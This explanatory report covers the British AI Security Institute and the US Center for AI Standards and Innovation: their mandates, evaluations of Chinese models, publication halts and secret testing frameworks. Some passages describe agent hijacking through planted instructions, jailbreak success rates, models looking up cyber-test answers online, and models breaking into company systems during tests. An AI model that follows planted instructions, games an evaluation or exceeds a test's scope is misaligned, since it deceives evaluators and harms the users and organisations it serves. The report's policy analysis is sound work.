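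The institute also lost its full-time technical head. On 23 September the government announced that Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung was stepping back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons and would also take a part-time post at Stanford University. Leung had helped to build the institute's research programme from the start. The institute can still draw on that experience and, through Leung, put its views to the taskforce, but someone else has to run the technical work every day.

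On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a package of defences against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists several measures:

- wider use of AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand;
- possible changes to a cyber security bill then before Parliament, to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses;
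- joint work by the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause an incident.

Narayan also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after discussions with developers and the US government. He told the developers that they should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. As in 2023, this was advice, and the developers still decided whether to release.

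### The letter of 29 November

Seven weeks later the institute's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister about a more general danger. On 30 November Burnham read part of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and published the letter the same day.

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They concluded that, on the current course, AI could improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it and that the resulting harm could be significant,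 though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They also warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes a much-repeated line to the directors' letter, that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those are the Prime Minister's own words, spoken between two quotations. The directors were more cautious than the Prime Minister, and a government that relies on the institute should use the directors' version.

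The letter's subject was part of the old mandate. The 2023 founding paper suggested that evaluations might track models' ability to create more powerful systems, and listed this under loss of control. Nearly two years after ministers removed "safety" from the name, the institute's most prominent public warning was about safety in the original sense. Kyle's promise of continuity held on this subject, and the institute's influence on it has grown.

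Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Humans should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good. He asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This meant it was now drafting standards for other countries to discuss, although its founders had said it would not determine regulation in the UK.

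### Who gained and who lost abroad

Governments that rely on the institute for evidence about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control have more of it than they did in 2024, and they can now use the institute as a source on crime too. The institute still studies manipulation, including in elections, but that work is less secure. No minister mentioned persuasion in February 2025, and the institute warns that its list of risks may change. The work continues because the institute's researchers and managers chose it, and a new minister could end it without contradicting anything Kyle said.

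Countries that had counted on the institute's bias work lost less than the mandate change suggests. They had two published studies, both of models that are now obsolete, and could no longer expect more. British tests of bias would have been only partly useful elsewhere anyway. The career test used British ideas about class, and would have missed prejudice involving caste, tribe or a minority language. A small team can write its own bias tests, because they need no secret knowledge and work on models already on sale. Few governments could replace the institute's work on biological weapons if the institute gave it up.

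The renaming also affected who could expect to see the results. The 2023 promise to share findings with countries where developers would deploy the models could have covered nearly every country. In his written statement, Kyle promised to share them with "our allies". The research agenda gives priority to the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners, with broader engagement for the International Network and other governments. Burnham has now made a wider offer than Kyle's by offering the institute's expertise to "other countries", not just allies, but he did so in a press release, as Kyle did when he announced the change of focus.

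## What changed when the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation?

Unlike the UK change, which was made in a single speech, the US change took more than four months. For most of that time, people outside the administration could not tell whether the institute would survive.

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), this ended a framework that had required companies to share safety data on advanced models with the federal government. The Conference Board, a business research group, pointed out that the revocation did not abolish the institute, which had a legal foundation separate from the order.

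Staff jobs became less secure. The institute had about 30 employees in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Two weeks later, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs, and called the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025), citing reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, described the institute as "effectively done for". That assessment was premature, since by September the institute's successor had published a comparison of seven models on 19 benchmarks.

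Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI began to reach government scientists and their outside partners in April. NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics, and Whitford asked how Republican priorities might now shape the way its staff evaluated AI.

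At the end of May, the institute's planned new name still included the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of a press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would instead be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

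### The six tasks

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June 2025, is the closest thing the US centre has to a charter. In it, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said that the centre would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". The following day, Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this "somewhat contradictory language" (Carvão, 2025). It is also unclear which standards Lutnick meant, because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

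The centre stayed inside NIST. Lutnick made it the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government and gave it six tasks.

The first task Lutnick listed was to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. The institute already did this, but its original assignment had covered safety as well as security. It had also included ways to authenticate AI-generated content, which Lutnick did not mention.

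The second task is closest to the old institute's work. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Most of what the two institutes had tested together in 2024 fits this description. The word "demonstrable" restricts the centre's work, because testers can show that a model can break into a practice network, but it is much harder to show that a future model might escape its operators' control. The words "such as" allow a director to pursue work on loss of control but do not require it.

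The third and fourth tasks were new, and both concern "adversary" systems, which in practice has meant Chinese ones. The third was to compare American and adversary models, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition, which is closer to market intelligence than to safety testing. The fourth was to look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The list limits this task to adversaries' systems, although Lutnick promised elsewhere in the statement to identify vulnerabilities in American systems too.

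The fifth task was to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The sixth was to represent American interests abroad.

Lutnick's list lasted. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still used it to describe the centre's work.

### Testing models and opposing foreign rules

In 2023 the Commerce Department told its new institute to align its work with that of similar bodies in allied countries. The sixth task Lutnick gave the centre was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre was also to work with another part of NIST to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

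The centre's duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American AI matters more to a state that relies on it than any of its other duties. Suppose a bank regulator in such a state learns from the centre that criminals can take over AI agents by hiding instructions in an email. The regulator proposes that banks may use only agents that pass a test for this weakness. If the weak agents run on a Chinese model, the centre's duties as a tester and as an advocate do not conflict. If they run on an American model and officials in Washington consider the rule burdensome, the centre has instructions to oppose a rule based on its own evidence, and the regulator has to negotiate against the people who best understand the weakness.

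This can do damage even if nobody falsifies a result. A testing body makes many small choices, such as which model to examine next, whether to publish, how to word a summary, and whether to let a specialist explain a finding to a foreign official. An official who knows that a result will support a foreign rule has a reason to make each choice a little differently, and the relying state sees only the finished product, if there is one.

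The Commerce Department promotes American business whoever is president, and it would have defended American companies against foreign rules even if Lutnick had left out the sixth task. His wording also allows for necessary regulation. But before June 2025 the testers could leave the lobbying to colleagues elsewhere in the department, so a foreign ministry could ask them a technical question without also asking its opponent in a trade dispute.

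### What the Action Plan added

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement. The centre appears in more than a dozen of its recommendations, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. The main assignments were:

- evaluating frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, in partnership with their developers;
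- looking for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, especially those used in critical infrastructure;
- studying how closely Chinese models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publishing evaluations "as appropriate";
- helping to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects;
- helping American developers protect their technology from spies and hackers;
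- writing guidance for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations, and holding meetings on the subject at least twice a year;
- working with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack.

The last of these restored some of what the word "safety" used to cover. The AI Action Plan acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that this makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. It also justified continued testing of American models on the grounds that their dangerous capabilities probably indicate what adversaries will soon have. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) listed the section on national security evaluations first among the parts that the Institute for Law & AI was "particularly excited about".

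The plan provides for public reports on Chinese models, but its recommendation on testing frontier models with their developers does not mention publishing anything. A state that relied on the center could therefore have seen in July 2025 that it was more likely to receive reports on Chinese models than reports on the tests done with developers.

The treatment of bias is just as uneven. The White House told the American centre to test for bias, but only in Chinese models and only for one kind of bias. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general AI risk management framework. British ministers had put bias outside their institute's focus five months earlier.

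America's AI Action Plan called for the United States to use its position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for AI governance that promotes innovation. It criticised many international efforts for favouring "burdensome regulations". The plan assigned this job to the State and Commerce departments and did not name the centre, so diplomats may do most of the arguing. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, and Lutnick had already given it a share of the work.

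### Did the core mission survive?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on emerging technology policy, welcomed the conversion. Its president, Brad Carson, credited support from both parties, industry and the public for "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He thought the attention to model evaluations and security flaws showed the administration understood that innovation and security belong together. In his view, the centre now needed enough money and authority. FedScoop also counted the institute's core responsibilities among the Biden policies that Trump had kept.

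Carvão became more critical within a month. On 4 June he had written that the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards. In July, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the government's vision of AI governance had shifted from prioritising long-term risk and public accountability to prioritising speed and competitiveness. They wrote that a focus on security is easier to measure but "potentially narrow", while "safety" implies a wider commitment to prevent harm.

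In March, about three months before the change, OpenAI, whose models the institute tested, proposed that the government turn the institute into a single "front door" for AI companies. Lutnick's phrase "primary point of contact" describes much the same idea, though this does not show that OpenAI wrote the policy.

Their other evidence is weaker because it comes from self-selected respondents to a government consultation, who were commenting on AI policy in general, not on the institute. They sorted the 10,068 public comments on the coming Action Plan and found that close to 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while a minority of Big Tech submissions (41%) supported faster development above all.

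Carson and Carvão disagree less than it seems, because Carson was describing the tests and Carvão their purpose. The agreements with developers, the work on weapons and cyberattacks, and the voluntary standards all survived. But the commitment to align with allied institutes was replaced by a duty to oppose some of their governments' rules. Both wrote before the centre had produced much under its new name, and its first major publication gave outsiders more evidence to judge it by.

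### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose open-weight R1 model became popular around the world in early 2025. On 30 September 2025 the centre published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and others were private ones the centre had built with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's summary of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

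The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The centre also compared the cost of reaching a given level of performance, since a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs more words or attempts. The model used in this comparison, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, matched DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks.

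The centre's security tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. When the centre used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

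The second pair of figures is more useful to a foreign government than the first. A risk twelve times as large as a tiny one is still small, but 94% means the model's refusals gave almost no protection against this technique.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, from a low base.

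Lutnick introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that they showed "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to every other government, though Lutnick presumably did not mean to warn them against using it. Press reports made the message stronger still. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, called the models "slower" than some American rivals, although speed is not among NIST's key findings.

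### The objections, and what outsiders can check

The harshest critic was Eric Hartford, who develops "uncensored" AI models and so has little sympathy for refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Apart from the rhetoric, he raises several objections, some better than others.

Hartford complained that the evaluation blurred three situations: using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China; downloading the model and running it on one's own computer, which sends data to nobody; and renting the model from another company, where privacy depends on that company. Hartford is right about privacy, and also right that the centre reported no backdoor or spyware. But hijacking has little to do with where the data goes, because an agent running on a ministry's own server can still follow malicious instructions planted in an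 email.

The centre compared DeepSeek with four American models, one of which, gpt-oss, is open. Hartford was therefore wrong to write that it had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. But his complaint about missing comparisons is partly right, because the centre left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. He suggested that open models in general have weaker safeguards, and a single other open model is weak evidence for whether a flaw is specific to Chinese models or common to open ones. Hartford also called the largest gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak". The 8% in NIST's summary is for the American models as a group, so one of them could have done much worse.

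Hartford was more convincing in pointing out that the centre had not tested American models for American bias. A government in Africa or Asia choosing between an American and a Chinese model would want to know about bias in both. The fault lies with the mandate rather than the testers, though, because their assignment under the Action Plan covered only Chinese talking points.

The last objection was that outsiders cannot inspect the private benchmarks. The usual defence is that developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have already seen a public test and its answers. A private test avoids this problem, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote it.

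A sceptical government can check much of the evaluation. It can download the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, rerun the public benchmarks, try well-known jailbreaks and ask politically sensitive questions in its own languages. It can also pay for access to the closed American models while their developers keep the same versions on sale. Prices and download counts are public, but the government cannot check the results on private benchmarks. The security findings against DeepSeek are therefore among the easier ones to confirm or refute, at least in outline. Hartford accepted that the models were easier to jailbreak and blamed a small budget for safety training.

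Some of the centre's other work counts against the charge that it simply favours American companies. In a separate analysis, NIST reported that its staff had read transcripts of cyber tests and found that some models had looked up the answers online. They identified three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its o3, but none for DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 or a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company.

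### Later Chinese models

The centre evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December 2025. It used a larger set of political questions than it had for DeepSeek, and NIST (2025) warned that the censorship scores from the two evaluations were not directly comparable. The larger set was probably a better test, but governments could not use the two reports to see whether Chinese models were becoming more censored.

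The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is the more careful one. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, it also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly, and ran its agent tests with an agent from Inspect, the British institute's free software.

To combine the results, the centre borrowed a method that psychologists use for school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as ability increases. The centre then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, giving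 equal weight to each of five fields. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. Both can be honest, because the answer depends heavily on which tests one counts, as some of the scores show:

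| Benchmark | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Built by the centre from a public platform | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
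| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests but fell well behind on the private ones. The public questions may have been in its training data, or the private tests may be harder and so reveal a larger gap. The cyber score is also less certain than it looks, because the centre estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

The British institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber skills, while the centre's estimate averages five fields, so the two do not conflict. A ministry worried about hackers should use the British estimate, because it is specific to cyber skills and implies less time to prepare.

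The centre's finding on cost was less favourable to the American side than its 2025 finding. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The centre published the result even though Lutnick was still Commerce Secretary.

In July 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. This time its findings on safeguards were favourable, as the model's seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than those of other open Chinese models. But NIST (2026) added that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however strong they are. This is also true of American open models, and the 2025 summary would have been more useful if it had included this point.

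All four of these evaluations tested a Chinese model and used American models mainly for comparison. They could therefore reveal a temptation to exaggerate foreign weaknesses, but not how the centre behaves when a result would embarrass an American company or help a foreign regulator. There is some sign of that temptation in Lutnick's remarks, though little in the measurements.

### New agreements with developers

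The centre's work on unreleased American models depends on agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk identifies the earlier agreements as those made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The centre now had agreements with five major American developers, up from the two its predecessor began with.

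By then the centre had better access to models and expertise than the old institute ever had. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do without first having to get around its refusals. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests or comment on them through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

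Other countries may not benefit much from the new agreements. Lutnick's statement referred to unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also support testing in classified environments, and the centre cannot freely share classified results. The 2024 agreements came with a plan to involve the UK institute, whereas the May 2026 announcement describes sharing information with developers and across the US government and mentions no foreign partner. The UK and US institutes did work together again in 2026, and NIST lists that joint work among the centre's publications, so their cooperation continued after the change of name.

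## Can other governments still see what the US centre finds?

By May 2026 the US centre had published reports on only a few of its more than 40 evaluations, so other governments were already seeing little of its work. In June, officials in Washington told it to stop publishing. The reports it is known to have released since then are about Chinese models.

Transformer reported that in May, soon after the centre announced its new agreements with developers, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described them and gave no explanation.

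### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

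The reported reason was national security. Officials increasingly feared that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That fear is partly justified, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to write a working attack could help a criminal do the same. Developers may also train their next models on test questions once they are public. But in 2024 the centre had published scores and grading methods without explaining how to carry out an attack.

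Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could look for security weaknesses. It released a public version, with extra safeguards, in the same week as the *Journal*'s report. Foreign governments lost a possible independent account of the model just as it became widely available.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed the order a week earlier, on 2 June. Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a new system for examining frontier models. The system had two main parts, both due within 60 days.

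The first is a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days' access. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

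The order does not mention the centre. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they need only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. Some officials told the *Journal* that the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group.

The order tells agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not mention Congress, the public or allied governments as recipients. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wrote to the White House about the halt on 26 June, read the order as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate. The text is less clear, because the "determination" it gives the director may only concern which models to cover. On either reading, the order does not require anyone to publish the assessments.

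Outside experts cannot check the classified benchmarks either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres already doing classified work for the Defense Department should assess the standards, and that NIST should publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The change would make the results more reliable and give foreign governments some confidence in the process, but they still wouldn't see the findings.

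The order also explains only part of the secrecy. Its benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, but the centre also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons. A halt meant to last only while agencies put the order into effect would not obviously need to cover those tests, although the reported worry about biological weapons may explain why it does.

The centre's agreements with developers had never guaranteed publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The centre and its predecessor published because their managers chose to and were allowed to. Once they were stopped, a foreign government that objected had no agreement or law to cite.

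### What the centre still published

The halt was only partial, at least at first. In July the centre assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and the centre and the UK institute published a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

The joint report was useful and quick. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the download release as still to come, so other governments could read about the model's hacking capabilities before criminals could run it on their own computers. In 2024, they waited four weeks after the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the institutes' findings.

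The testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if told to and given a way in. The test was limited because the practice network had no active defenders. On a separate set of 41 tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed a full exploit, while the leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

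That comparison weakens the security argument for the halt. If it is dangerous to publish how well American models can hack, it was also dangerous in a report on Kimi K3. More likely, officials objected to reports *about* American models but could accept American scores in a report that showed a Chinese model far behind. They may also have thought a comparative score was safe to publish but a full report was not. The instruction is not public, so its exact scope is uncertain.

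Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, citing press reports that the centre had left Chinese Communist Party propaganda and censorship out of its latest evaluations. The AI Action Plan required the centre to study both. An education ministry considering a free Chinese model for its schools would have wanted those results, which have little to do with hacking or weapons.

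By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the executive order. They had finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, so at least part of the stated reason for the pause no longer applied.

In late July, NIST also unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform may help outsiders compare models, but it does not replace what the centre learns from developers before a launch.

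### What Congress asked

Members of both parties objected to the halt, for somewhat different reasons. Budd told Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported a larger role for the NSA and asked only that the two bodies work together and that the centre be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

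Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification for blocking the reports and removing the documents about company agreements. He wanted an answer by 1 September. He also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda.

Both letters are mostly about American interests. Budd wanted to help American developers, and Khanna wanted the US government to understand a rival's technology. Neither asked what had happened to the allied governments that used the reports. Those governments may still benefit if Congress succeeds, since anyone can read a report on a public website.

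### A framework without a public text

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised the voluntary tests. A few days earlier Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cyber security tests, and OpenAI had reported a similar incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests the next day. The official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

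Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also withheld the document itself and the date companies would start using it. The text was still secret five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, had asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's case that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

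The claim about releases goes further than the order, which rules out compulsory approval. But companies may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" request, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The claim about customers was stronger, and the government's list of records later gave it some support.

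The first response came quickly and contained 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for joining a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

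On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal:

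| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; cyber information-sharing law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; cyber information-sharing law; confidential business information |

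The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that it had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies had given it for security purposes. A developer would understandably not want its rivals to read its customer list. The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is harder to assess. A hostile state might learn something from them if they contain the threshold for a covered model, but the danger is hard to see if they only explain how a company submits a model and who signs for it.

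The messages to labs began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers for early access before the rules were finished. A foreign government cannot tell whether those customers include any public body outside the United States.

In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. A win for Protect Democracy would help other governments only a little, because the lawsuit is about the rules for testing and none of the four narrowed requests is for a test result.

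### A centre without a permanent director

The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, four days after he took the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

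Chris Fall took over as head of the centre. In May he said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). He resigned in July, after three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced him out too. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while keeping his NIST post. Khanna wrote in August that a permanent director was reportedly still several weeks away, and in November the Associated Press found the post still vacant.

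The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill to put the centre into law would give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million, and proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it. At a hearing in July, Kratsios, the president's science director, agreed that the centre needed more resources, because people who can test frontier models can easily earn more at private companies. A month earlier, other officials had stopped the centre's testers from publishing.

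The second name change, in autumn 2026, seems to have been mostly a change of vocabulary. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new title by the following day. By contrast, when Lutnick gave the centre its new name in June 2025, he also gave it six tasks.

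### Reporting to the White House

A change in who the centre reports to could matter more than its name. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The report, carried by ABC News, does not identify the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

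There is a reasonable argument for the arrangement. A body with $10 million and no permanent head has little influence in the Commerce Department, let alone over the NSA or the Treasury. If its staff report to people close to the president, other agencies may take its findings more seriously, and it may get money more easily. The British institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026 and has kept publishing, so being close to political power does not by itself stop a testing body from publishing.

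Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology.

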